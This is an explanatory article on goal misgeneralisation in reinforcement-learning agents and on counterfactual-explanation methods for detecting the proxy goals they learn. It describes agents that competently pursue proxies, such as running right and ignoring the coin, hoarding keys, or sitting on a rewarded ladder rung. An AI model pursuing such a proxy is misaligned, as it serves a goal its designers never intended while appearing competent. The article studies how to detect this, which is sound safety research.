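# Using counterfactual explanations to detect goal misgeneralisation in learned policies

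## What are goal misgeneralisation and counterfactual explanations?

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained machine-learning system stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its designers wanted. A counterfactual explanation accounts for a decision by describing a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. AI safety researchers study goal misgeneralisation, while counterfactual explanations grew out of work on explaining automated decisions, such as a refused loan, to the people they affect. Someone who has watched a system do well in training may still not know what goal it has learned. A suitable change to the system's input might reveal that goal.

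### Agents, rewards and policies

Most experiments on goal misgeneralisation use reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the *state* of its environment and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. Training searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. It usually discounts later rewards, so the total from a given moment on is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. Training produces a *policy*, the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to its action, or to probabilities over actions.

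The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. The state is the picture on the screen, the actions are moves such as running and jumping, and the policy is a neural network that maps pixels to moves. CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of games in which a program generates many different levels, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few routes.

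Training an agent of this sort often involves two components. The *actor* is the policy itself, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow each state. Training uses those estimates to adjust the actor. Only the actor chooses moves, so an explanation of the agent's behaviour has to be about the actor. The critic may have learned something different, as it did in CoinRun.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

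Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably. When they moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still got through the level competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The agent had been rewarded only for collecting the coin, but because collecting it and running to the right required the same moves in training, the agent had learned to run to the right.

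Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, a policy trained on a reward R undergoes goal misgeneralisation when some aspect of the environment changes and the policy then earns little of R, because it continues to act capably but appears to optimise a different reward R′. R stands for the *intended goal*, and R′ is a *proxy*, a feature or outcome that coincides with the intended goal in training but may not elsewhere. They add a statistical test of whether behaviour is goal-directed at all. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they don't specify how low the reward must fall. This hardly matters for an agent that runs past the coin, but it would matter for one that still collected four coins in five. The definition also doesn't single out one proxy. Heading for a tall, left-facing wall would explain the CoinRun result just as well as running to the right, and follow-up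 tests were needed to distinguish the two.

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, the training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to acquire robust capabilities, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves that fail as soon as anything changes. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but correlates with it much less, or even negatively, in the new environment. Both conditions are easily met, because almost any real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. They are not sufficient, however, because an agent that could learn the proxy might still learn the goal. Which of the two it learns depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, which are their built-in tendencies to favour some solutions over others. Langosco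 and colleagues expect the agent to learn the proxy if the proxy uses simpler features than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback.

Their other experiments vary the kind of proxy. In one, a mouse learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner, so its proxy was a location. The experimenters also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and widened that region step by step. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A proxy can therefore survive training even when it only imperfectly predicts where the cheese is.

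A second maze experiment removed position as a cue by training the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. When the agent was then put in a maze with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding runs in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). This is goal misgeneralisation if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow objects. The reward function was correct in every training level, but it fit both goals equally well because the target was always a yellow line.

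In the game of keys and chests, the agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key it could find did well. Test mazes held twice as many keys as chests. The agent had learned to pursue keys as a proxy for the goal of opening chests, and it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless to it. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys shown in its own inventory, in the corner of the screen.

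Including training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour helps reduce goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin at test, and more randomisation helped further. This doesn't establish 2% as a general threshold, because they tested only one game and no smaller share above zero. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three grid-world games of the same type and varied the share of these *proxy-distinguishing* levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, agents in two of the games kept misgeneralising until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where a mouse had to choose between cheese and a dish, about 1%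 was enough.

Goal misgeneralisation also occurs outside games and reinforcement learning. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave Gopher, a now outdated large language model, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, the computer asked the user for the unknown values before it answered. Given new expressions with one or three unknowns, Gopher asked for the values it needed and then answered. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered only after the user had told it. The prompt had instructed it to give the value once all variables were known, but every example had included a question before the answer, and the behaviour fits the proxy "ask at least once, then compute". The case shows that goal misgeneralisation can occur without a reward or a moving agent, as long as the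 examples fit two different goals.

### Two failures that look similar

Goal misgeneralisation differs from *capability failure*, in which the agent stops acting competently towards any goal. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues produced a capability failure in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the agent's input image. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation is stricter than the original because it also requires the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally test this by asking whether a little extra tuning would make the system do the task well. If the system could not do the task at all, they count the case as a capability failure. They add that ascribing a goal to a system describes its behaviour and does not require the system to represent the goal or desire to reach it.

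The distinction matters for safety. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed skilfully and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so competence made the outcome worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues more generally that a better learned model of the world would probably reduce capability failures in agents that plan with one, but that if an agent's learned representation of reward is systematically wrong, better planning makes it pursue the wrong outcomes more efficiently.

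A wrongly specified reward is a separate problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, call it goal misspecification, meaning that the goal developers give the system is itself an imperfect stand-in for what they want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The experimenters had trained a reward function instead of using the game's own score. That function rewarded the agent for reaching the top rung, so the agent stayed there indefinitely.

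Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two cases in a footnote by how well the agent scores on the reward it was trained on. An agent with a misspecified reward behaves badly but scores well on that reward, while the agent in CoinRun scores badly on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two faults can occur together, since a designer may specify the reward imperfectly and the system may then generalise even that reward in an unwanted way.

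### Explanation by changing the input

The modern form of counterfactual explanation comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a paper on data-protection law. Wachter and colleagues asked what a company could usefully tell a person about an automated decision without revealing the millions of numbers inside its model. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000, and could explain that it would have made the loan if the income had been £45,000. In general, the explanation is that the model returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and that it would have returned p′ if those variables had had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with all other variables constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible, giving what Wachter and colleagues call, in a phrase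 borrowed from philosophy, the "closest possible world" in which the decision comes out differently.

Closeness needs a measure. Write f for the model, x for the original input, x′ for the changed one and y′ for the output one asks about. Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

and raise the weight λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The distance d adds up the changes in the individual features, each divided by a measure of how much that feature typically varies in the data. A unit of change therefore costs less in a feature that varies a great deal, and the sum of absolute changes favours solutions that alter few features and leave the rest alone.

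The choice of d strongly affected the results when Wachter and colleagues applied the method to a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They asked what would have had to be different for a student to receive an average prediction. With plain Euclidean distance, and race restricted to the two values in the data, the search produced absurd grade averages, one of them negative. With the scaled distance, it left the grade average alone and changed the exam score. For one Black student, it raised the exam score from 28 to 33.5 and changed race to white, which was evidence that the prediction depended on race. For the white students in the sample, the nearest change under the same distance never involved race, although the same network had made the predictions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that, in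 any use of the method, a decision depends on a feature if the change that flips it includes that feature, but a feature's absence from the change does not prove it irrelevant.

They also warn that searching for counterfactuals in images is the same as searching for adversarial perturbations, which are changes that people can barely see but that make a classifier give a wildly different answer. The altered image is close to the original but seems to lie just outside the range of real images, whereas a useful counterfactual has to be possible as well as close.

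The direct way to apply counterfactual explanations to reinforcement learning is to treat the policy π as the model, a state s as its input, and an action as its output. A *counterfactual state* is then a changed version s′ of the state s, as close to the original as possible, on which the policy chooses a different action, so that π(s′) ≠ π(s). Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual definition of a counterfactual explanation does not carry over unchanged. A loan decision is a single event, whereas an agent's action is one step in a sequence and may serve a goal many steps ahead. This possible link to a goal makes counterfactual states interesting for goal misgeneralisation. It also makes them hard to interpret, because a change that makes the agent step left instead of jump may concern the goal or only a monster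 in the way.

A counterfactual question about an agent can change its input, its action or its policy. Suppose the CoinRun agent runs right, underneath a coin on a ledge. One question is whether it would still have run right if the coin had been absent from the picture. This is the kind of question considered here. It changes the input, and can be answered by running the policy on the altered picture. Another question is what would have happened if the agent had jumped at that moment. This changes the action but not the input, and the answer depends on how the game responds. A third is how the whole episode would have gone under a different policy, perhaps one trained with coins in random places. Changing the action shows what the agent missed, and changing the policy shows how another agent would have fared, but neither tests which features of the picture this policy responds to.

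### Causal graphs and interventions

Researchers use causal models to define exactly what it means to change one thing and leave the rest alone. A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A *structural causal model* adds an equation for each variable that calculates its value from its direct causes and unobserved noise.

A stripped-down CoinRun is enough to show how this works. The agent stands in the middle of a corridor. The end wall W is on the left or on the right, the coin C is on the left or on the right, and the agent takes an action A, which is to run left or right. The program that builds the levels draws a random value U, left or right with equal probability, and the equations are

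W = U, and C = W.

The coin is always at the wall. The two candidate policies are running to the coin (A = C) and running to the wall (A = W). In the graph, arrows lead from U to W and from W to C. The arrow into A starts at C for the coin-seeking policy and at W for the wall-seeking policy.

Someone who merely observes training episodes cannot tell the policies apart. Whenever the coin is on the left, the agent runs left, whichever policy it has. An *intervention*, written do(C = left), is different. It deletes the equation C = W, puts C = left in its place and keeps the other equations. The wall is still on either side with equal probability. The coin-seeking agent now runs left every time, the wall-seeking agent only half the time:

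- P(A = left | C = left) = 1 for both policies;
- P(A = left | do(C = left)) = 1 if A = C, and 1/2 if A = W.

Some interventions cannot separate a goal from a proxy. Under do(W = left), the equation C = W still holds, so the coin moves with the wall and both agents run left. Which interventions can separate them depends on the causal structure of the environment.

We can also use the model to answer questions about a single episode. If the wall and the coin were on the right and the agent ran right, U must have been "right". To find what the agent would have done if the coin had been on the left, we keep that value of U, set C to "left", and work through the equations again. The coin-seeking agent would have run left, and the wall-seeking agent would still have run right.

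Wachter and colleagues do not use such a model of the world. They compare their altered variables to the "mini-surgeries" of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose structural equations the example follows, but they treat the inputs as independent of one another because accurate causal models are difficult to build and explain. This is defensible for their purpose, because a counterfactual explanation describes what a decision depends on, even if that is nonsense. They give the example of someone who thinks a man is trustworthy because he is a Capricorn. It can be true that she would think otherwise if he were not a Capricorn, even if star signs have nothing to do with character. Similarly, an experimenter can paint the coin out of a CoinRun image and see what the policy does without knowing how the game builds its levels. However, the edited image may show a situation that the game would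 never produce and that never appeared in the policy's training.

### Why training scores are not enough

Good training results are equally consistent with an agent pursuing the intended goal and with it pursuing the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalise this by calling a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. Training on such a level does not discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy optimally. Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and rewards are scaled so that the total for any level lies between 0 and 1. Compared with the best possible policy, one that pursues the proxy optimally everywhere loses no reward on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so it loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the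 best possible, it can stop at this one whenever α is no larger than ε.

If a share β of the levels in the new environment are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy can lose more than C in reward on each of them, the same policy can fall short by more than βC. With α = ε = 0.01, β close to 1 and C = 0.5, an agent within 0.01 of a perfect training score could lose about half of the attainable reward once it leaves training. In the original CoinRun experiment α was zero, so even a perfect training score would not have ruled out such a policy. The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists. It does not establish how often training will find one, but a designer whose only evidence is a high training score still has reason for concern.

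Changing an input can provide another kind of evidence. For example, we can move only the coin in an ordinary training picture where the coin is beside the wall. This creates a proxy-distinguishing situation, in which the policy's action may depend on whether it responds to the coin or the wall. But someone must first think of the wall as a possible proxy. A search for counterfactual states instead looks for a small change to the picture that would alter the action, so it may reveal a proxy that nobody had suspected.

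## How is a counterfactual state found?

To find a counterfactual state, we start from a state s in which the policy π chooses the action π(s), and look for the state s′ that

minimises d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) ≠ π(s),

where d measures the size of the change. If π gives probabilities, π(s) here means the most probable action. A stricter version of the problem names the new action a′ in advance and requires π(s′) = a′. For a CoinRun agent that is running right, the looser version looks for anything that would stop it from running right, while the stricter one might look for a change that would make it run left.

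*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counted only five methods that explain a policy through counterfactual states. They differ mainly in which states they consider as candidates and in how they measure d.

### What makes a counterfactual state good

Researchers judge a counterfactual state s′ by four criteria. *Validity* means the policy chooses the new action in s′. *Closeness*, which most papers call proximity, means the total change from the original state s is small. *Sparsity* means few features change. *Realism*, or plausibility, means s′ looks like a state of the game, and some researchers also want it to be reachable from s.

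Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, express the first three as numbers for images. Validity is the share of generated images on which the policy takes the requested action. For an image made up of S colour values between 0 and 255,

closeness = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₁ / (255 · S) and sparsity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₀ / S,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes and ‖·‖₀ counts the values that changed. These two can disagree sharply. Brightening every value by 1 gives a closeness of 0.996 and a sparsity of 0. Painting out a white object on a black background that covers 1% of the picture gives 0.99 on both. On closeness alone, a change that nobody would notice beats the removal of the object.

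Realism conflicts with closeness because the nearest input that changes the action is often one the game could never produce. It can also conflict with validity, since a model trained to generate realistic game images may generate one that does not change the action. Requiring realism can also make goal misgeneralisation harder to detect. In CoinRun, an image with the coin away from the wall would distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, but it is unrealistic by the standard of the original training levels.

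### One policy, two nearest states

The choice of d can decide which feature an explanation mentions. Consider a corridor three cells high and seven columns long. The agent stands on the floor in column 4, a barrier fills all three cells of column 6, and a coin lies on the floor in column 7. The policy is to run towards the coin, but to jump if the barrier is in the next column on the way. The agent therefore runs right. Suppose we may move the barrier and the coin but not the agent. Two changes are worth comparing:

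| Change | Columns moved | Cells changed | New action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier from column 6 to column 5 | 1 | 6 | jump |
| Coin from column 7 to column 3 | 4 | 2 | run left |

If d counts the columns by which objects move, the nearest counterfactual state has the barrier right next to the agent. If d instead counts the cells whose contents change, much as a pixel comparison would, moving the barrier changes six cells, because it empties three and fills three others. Moving the coin changes only two, so the nearest counterfactual states are the three with the coin on the left, in column 1, 2 or 3.

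The policy is the same throughout, but we learn about an obstacle from the barrier state and about what the agent is heading for from the coin state. Neither distance is wrong. If we require a′ to be "run left", both distances give the coin state, but we have to have thought of asking about running left first.

### Changes too small to see

Wachter and colleagues' warning about adversarial perturbations also applies to agents. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) call counterfactual explanations formally equivalent to *adversarial examples*, the inputs these perturbations produce. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two coincide, and derive upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

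Suppose that changing forty scattered pixels by one shade each makes a CoinRun agent run left. The change is valid, close and sparse, and it shows that the policy's decision is unstable at this picture. But the coin, the wall and the monsters have not moved, so we learn nothing about which of them the agent was heading for. Browne and Swift argue that such a change differs from an explanatory one in its semantics, that is, in whether the altered terms mean anything to us. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require a way to interpret what the hidden layers represent.

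Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proposes a formal distinction in which an adversarial example, unlike a counterfactual, must be misclassified and need only be close enough to the original input, not as close as possible. In his example of handwritten digits, redrawing the lower left-hand line of a six turns it into a five, which is a reasonable counterfactual. Scattering dots around a zero can also make a network classify it as a five, but this is an adversarial example because anyone would still read it as a zero.

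This distinction is hard to apply to agents, because an action has no true label. The closest substitute is the action that would best serve the intended goal. By that standard, running left after forty pixels have changed shade is an error. If we move only the wall to the left, a wall-seeking agent will also run left, away from the coin. That is an error too, but the change that caused it is one of the most informative we could make. To detect a wrong goal, we need changes to features that people can recognise, whether or not the resulting action is correct.

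An invisible change can also be meaningful. Freiesleben describes a dispute about why adversarial examples exist. On one account, they exploit features that predict well in the training data but that people do not use. If so, the forty pixels might belong to a real proxy that we have no name for.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, applied an existing pixel-based method to Atari games. Even after they searched extensively for good settings, the method produced images that were either identical to the original or covered in "snow". They warn against judging a counterfactual's quality by the probability of the new action, because the policy may give that action a high probability both on images that obviously don't come from the game and on images with imperceptible adversarial changes.

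### Exact search over named features

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, avoid pixels altogether. In their method, the user describes each state by a list of named factors. Numerical factors, such as a coordinate, have an order, while categorical factors, such as a colour, do not. The distance between two states is

d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| over the numerical factors + the number of categorical factors that differ.

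In the corridor example, this is the number of columns moved if the user treats both positions as numerical. If the user instead treats the coin's column as categorical, any move of the coin counts as 1, and the search returns the barrier state and all three coin states. The result therefore depends on a choice the user makes before the search.

Two states are neighbours if the distance between them is 1. The search starts at s and spreads outwards from neighbour to neighbour. When it reaches a state in which the policy still chooses the original action, it adds that state to the *robustness region* and queues the state's neighbours. When the policy chooses another action, the search records the state as part of the boundary and does not queue its neighbours. The boundary states nearest to s are the *minimal counterfactuals*. The search finds all of them because the policy chooses the original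 action in every state closer to s than the nearest counterfactual. A shortest path to a minimal counterfactual therefore stays inside the region until its last step. For large environments, a shortened version of the search stops once it has examined every state at the distance of the first counterfactual.

Every result is valid because the search runs the policy itself on each state. The smallest possible change is one step in a factor that a person has named, so no change can be invisible. This protection depends on the choice of factors, and Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that the results may be harder to interpret if the factors are raw pixels.

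One test of the method used Taxi, a standard exercise in which a cab on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger and drives to one of four landmarks. In one state, the cab was at the passenger's location and the trained policy chose to pick the passenger up. Moving either the cab or the passenger made the policy choose to drive instead. The robustness region contained three states that differed only in the destination, so the policy ignored the destination when it chose to pick the passenger up.

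Unlike a nearest change, the robustness region can show that a feature is irrelevant, because it lists changes that do not affect the action. If a CoinRun agent's region contained every possible position of the coin, with everything else unchanged, we would know that the agent was ignoring the coin in that situation.

The size of the region is harder to interpret. In a state where the cab should drive south, the fully trained policy drove south, and its region contained 125 states. A half-trained policy drove north, away from the passenger, and its region contained only the original state. For the pick-up decision, however, the region shrank from nine states to three as the policy improved, because picking up is right only in very specific circumstances. Elashkin and Grumberg interpret a region of two states in another grid world as a sign of brittleness. But a small region can also be a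 sign of precision, and distinguishing the two requires knowledge of the task.

The search also includes states that can't occur in play, which make up 96 of the 500 states in Taxi. This helps us because the method can then separate a coin from a wall that always accompanied it in training. However, someone has to supply the factors, and the number of states to examine can grow very quickly with the number of factors.

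### Looking up a recorded state

The simplest way to get a realistic picture is to reuse one that the game has already produced. Olson and colleagues did this as a baseline for their own method. They let the agent play for 25 million steps, with some random moves for variety. At each step they stored the picture, the action and the agent's internal representation of the picture, a list of 256 numbers from the second-to-last layer of its network. To explain why the agent did not take action a′ in a new state, the baseline searches the records with action a′ for the one whose 256 numbers are closest to the new state's, and displays its picture.

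Using recorded states avoids adversarial noise because no pixels are altered. But even with 25 million records, the nearest one was not always close to the original state, and when two states differ in many ways, we can't tell which difference changed the action. Distance in the agent's internal representation also may not match how similar two states look to a viewer. CoinRun has a more basic limitation. If the records come from the original training levels, none of them shows the coin away from the wall, so the method can never return a proxy-distinguishing situation.

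### Generating a new picture

Olson and colleagues' main method generates a new frame that stays close to the original. It requires access to the agent's network, which they split into two parts. The first part, A, turns a frame s into 256 numbers, z = A(s), and the second, the last layer, turns z into action probabilities π(z). They train several more networks on frames from the agent's play.

An *encoder* E compresses each frame into 16 numbers, and a *generator* G redraws the frame from those numbers and the action probabilities. Training minimises the average of

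‖G(E(s), π(A(s))) − s‖².

Giving G different action probabilities later should produce a frame that suits the new action. With this loss alone, G learned to ignore the probabilities, because E(s) already contained everything needed to redraw the frame. Olson and colleagues therefore add a *discriminator* D, which learns to predict the action probabilities from E(s) by minimising ‖D(E(s)) − π(A(s))‖². At the same time, they train E to make D's predictions as uncertain as possible by adding the term −λH(D(E(s))) to the loss, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. E(s) then retains details such as the background but loses whatever bears on the choice of action, so G has to get that information from the probabilities. If the weight λ is very high, G draws unrealistic frames, and if it is low, new probabilities hardly alter the frame.

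The method still needs suitable new probabilities. Simply setting the probability of a′ to 1 could give G an input unlike anything the agent normally produces, and the picture would suffer. So Olson and colleagues train another pair of networks, a *Wasserstein autoencoder*, to compress z into 128 numbers and restore it. Its loss combines the error in restoring z with a penalty that keeps the compressed space free of gaps, so that a small step in it leads to another plausible state of the agent's network. Writing E_w for the compressing network, D_w for the restoring one and z_w for a point in the compressed space, the search starts at E_w(A(s)) and follows the gradient to minimise

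‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′)).

The squared distance keeps the result near the original, and the logarithm falls as a′ becomes more probable. D_w turns the final point back into a z, which the agent's last layer turns into action probabilities. G combines these probabilities with E(s) to generate the counterfactual frame. In a Space Invaders example, the agent moved left while shooting. The counterfactual frame lacks one enemy, and the new action is to move right.

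A generator can leave small objects out of the frames it produces. A frame has so many easily reconstructed background pixels that their combined errors can outweigh the error from omitting a bullet, so Olson and colleagues ignore tiny errors during training. A coin is also small, and a generator that omits it would be useless for deciding whether an agent pursues coins.

The method guards against adversarial noise by searching in the compressed space instead of among pixels, and by using a network trained on game frames to generate the image. But training never checks that the agent actually chooses a′ when given the finished frame. When Huber and colleagues tested this on five agents, the agents chose a′ for only 17% to 28% of the frames. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reproduces a frame, generated by Olson and colleagues' method, that is supposed to show when an agent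 playing Ms. Pac-Man would move left, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the frame.

Huber and colleagues' own method, GANterfactual-RL, treats the problem as translation. Image-translation programs can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while keeping the background. Here, all states in which the agent chooses the same action form one domain, and the program translates a state from the domain "run right", say, into the domain "run left". A generator G takes a state s and the requested action a′ and draws G(s, a′). A discriminator has two jobs, to tell generated pictures from real ones and to predict which action the agent takes in a picture. Training the generator combines three aims:

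- the discriminator should take the new picture for a real one;
- the discriminator should predict a′ for it;
- translating the picture back to the original action a should restore the original, which means keeping ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁ small.

The last aim discourages the generator from changing anything that does not affect the action. The method needs no access to the agent's network, only pictures labelled with the actions the agent chose. Huber and colleagues collect these from play, discard steps with random moves, remove duplicates and balance the number of examples per action. Without this preparation, validity for one of their Pac-Man agents fell from 59% to 45%.

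Across three Pac-Man agents and two Space Invaders agents, 46% to 70% of the new pictures produced the requested action. This is much better than the earlier method and well above chance for five or six actions, but the other 30% to 54% misrepresent what the agent would do. The generator learns to produce pictures for which the discriminator predicts the requested action, and the discriminator only approximates the policy. The check may also add some failures, because the agent normally receives four successive frames, from which it can detect motion, and Huber and colleagues fed it the same generated frame four times. An investigator can run the policy on each picture and discard the failures, although neither method includes this step.

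Both generators share a weakness that no such filter would remove. They learn from recorded play which features occur with which action. In a game where the coin and the wall are sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, but always together, a translation from "run right" to "run left" would probably move both. The picture would be realistic and valid, but we could not tell from it which of the two the agent follows. Huber and colleagues did find that their method leaves an irrelevant object unchanged. In their Space Invaders example, the generator changed the laser cannon for the normal agent but not for the agent that could not see its own cannon. But a proxy is a harder case, because it coincides with the intended goal throughout the training data.

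### Searching among reachable states

In their survey, Gajcin and Dusparic object that existing methods explain an agent's decisions by state features alone and leave out goals and objectives. They add that two states can look alike but be many moves apart. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) addresses this distance problem by searching for a sequence of actions A that leads from s to a state s′ in which the policy chooses a′. It scores each sequence on three properties.

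*Reachability* is the number of actions in the sequence, R = len(A). *Fidelity* measures how likely the agent would be to take those actions itself. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities of the individual actions, calculated from the agent's own estimates of their value, then

F = 1 − p₁p₂…pₙ.

*Stochastic certainty* concerns environments with an element of chance, where the same sequence can lead to different states:

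S = 1 − P(the policy chooses a′ after the sequence A).

The method minimises L = αR + βF + γS, with R scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Low values of F and S are therefore good, despite their names. The paper is inconsistent about this, because its formula for estimating S leaves out the "1 −" and its list of settings gives all three weights as −1. But it clearly states its aim, which is to find short, likely sequences that reliably lead to a′.

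Suppose a path has two actions, which the agent would take with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and seven out of ten simulated attempts end in a state where the agent chooses a′. Then F = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 and S = 0.3. Dividing the path's length by a limit of 20 actions gives R = 0.1. With all weights equal to 1, the path scores 0.68. A path with a single action that the agent would almost never take could score worse, because F would be close to 1.

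To find good paths, the method builds a tree with s at its root. In each round it selects a promising or little-explored state, tries every action there, scores the resulting states and passes the scores back towards the root. After 300 rounds it discards every state in which the policy does not choose a′ and returns the best of the rest, so all its results are valid. They are also realistic because the environment produced them, and they cannot contain adversarial noise unless the environment generates it.

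Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent has to shoot a dragon while trees grow back and block its line of fire. RACCER found a counterfactual there in 75% of cases, and all were realistic. GANterfactual-RL always produced a state, but only 76% of its states were realistic and 58% were valid. Of RACCER's 123 failures, 80 involved an action that a well-trained agent would never take in that situation, so no counterfactual existed. The comparison favours RACCER in some respects, because GANterfactual-RL was designed for images and automatically received the worst score on the three path-based measures whenever its state did not appear in a search tree rooted at s.

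RACCER was built to advise users on what they could do to obtain a different decision, and the design that suits it to this purpose limits it as a test for goals. In CoinRun, the agent can move itself but can't move the coin away from the wall, so a search that begins in an ordinary training level will never reach a state in which the coin and the wall are apart. RACCER's preference for likely actions keeps the search even closer to familiar situations. Someone would have to change the level itself to separate the coin from the wall.

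### How the methods compare in 2026

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, put several of these methods into one software library and tested them on a more practical task. They trained an agent to move bikes between five stations in a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme. Each state has 38 features, including the weather and the number of bikes at each station. For each action, the agent chooses where to collect bikes, where to take them and how many to move, up to ten.

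Besides the original RACCER, the library has two variants that replace the tree search with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly modifies a population of action sequences and keeps the best ones. RACCER-Advance searches forward from the current state. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and looks for a different past that would have led to a different action now. The library also includes a version of GANterfactual-RL that takes lists of features instead of images. Gajcin and colleagues chose 100 states in which the gap between the best and the worst action was large, and each method found a counterfactual for 99 of them.

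| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training beforehand | about 50,000 s | none | none | none |
| Time per explanation | under 1 ms | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |
| Features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A company that needs an immediate answer would have to accept more than half a day of training and some impossible states, such as a station holding more bikes than it has room for. A company that can wait half a minute or more can avoid both. The methods scored almost the same on closeness, between 0.557 and 0.567.

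The share of changed features matters most for detecting a goal. Even RACCER changed 31% of the 38 features, or about twelve, and GANterfactual-RL changed about 26. If twelve features differ between two states, the change of action does not show which of them the policy responded to. Gajcin and colleagues also accepted any change of action, so sending six bikes instead of five would have been enough. They did not include exact search or retrieval of recorded states, or test whether the explanations helped anyone.

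### Changing the policy or explaining a pattern

Instead of changing the state, one can look for a small change to the policy. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, present a method called COUNTERPOL, which looks for the smallest such change that would bring the agent's average total reward J to a chosen target R. Starting from the original policy π₀, it minimises

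|J(π) − R| + k · KL(π₀ ‖ π),

where the KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities of the two policies differ, and k sets the importance of staying close. In each round, the algorithm plays some episodes with the current policy, estimates J and adjusts the policy a little. Because the KL term can hold the policy too near its starting point to reach the target, the algorithm periodically replaces π₀ in the formula with the current policy. The final policy is then close to its most recent reference point, but it may have moved some distance from the original. The result shows how an agent could do better or worse, not what the original policy responds to.

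A counterfactual state explains one decision, but pursuing a goal is a pattern across many decisions. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a music service that answers 10% of all requests with the same song. No single choice looks wrong, so explaining one would not reveal the fault. They define a behaviour by a function m that gives each policy a number, usually an average of action probabilities over a chosen set of observations. Tailgating, for instance, could be measured as the average probability of not slowing down when another car is close ahead.

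One of their measures compares two observations:

m(π) = π(a | o₁) − π(a | o₂).

For CoinRun, o₁ could be an ordinary picture with the coin on the right, o₂ could be the same picture with the coin moved to the left, and a could be running right. A value near zero would mean that moving the coin made almost no difference to that action. Averaging over many such pairs would measure how strongly the policy responds to the coin in general, which a single counterfactual state cannot do.

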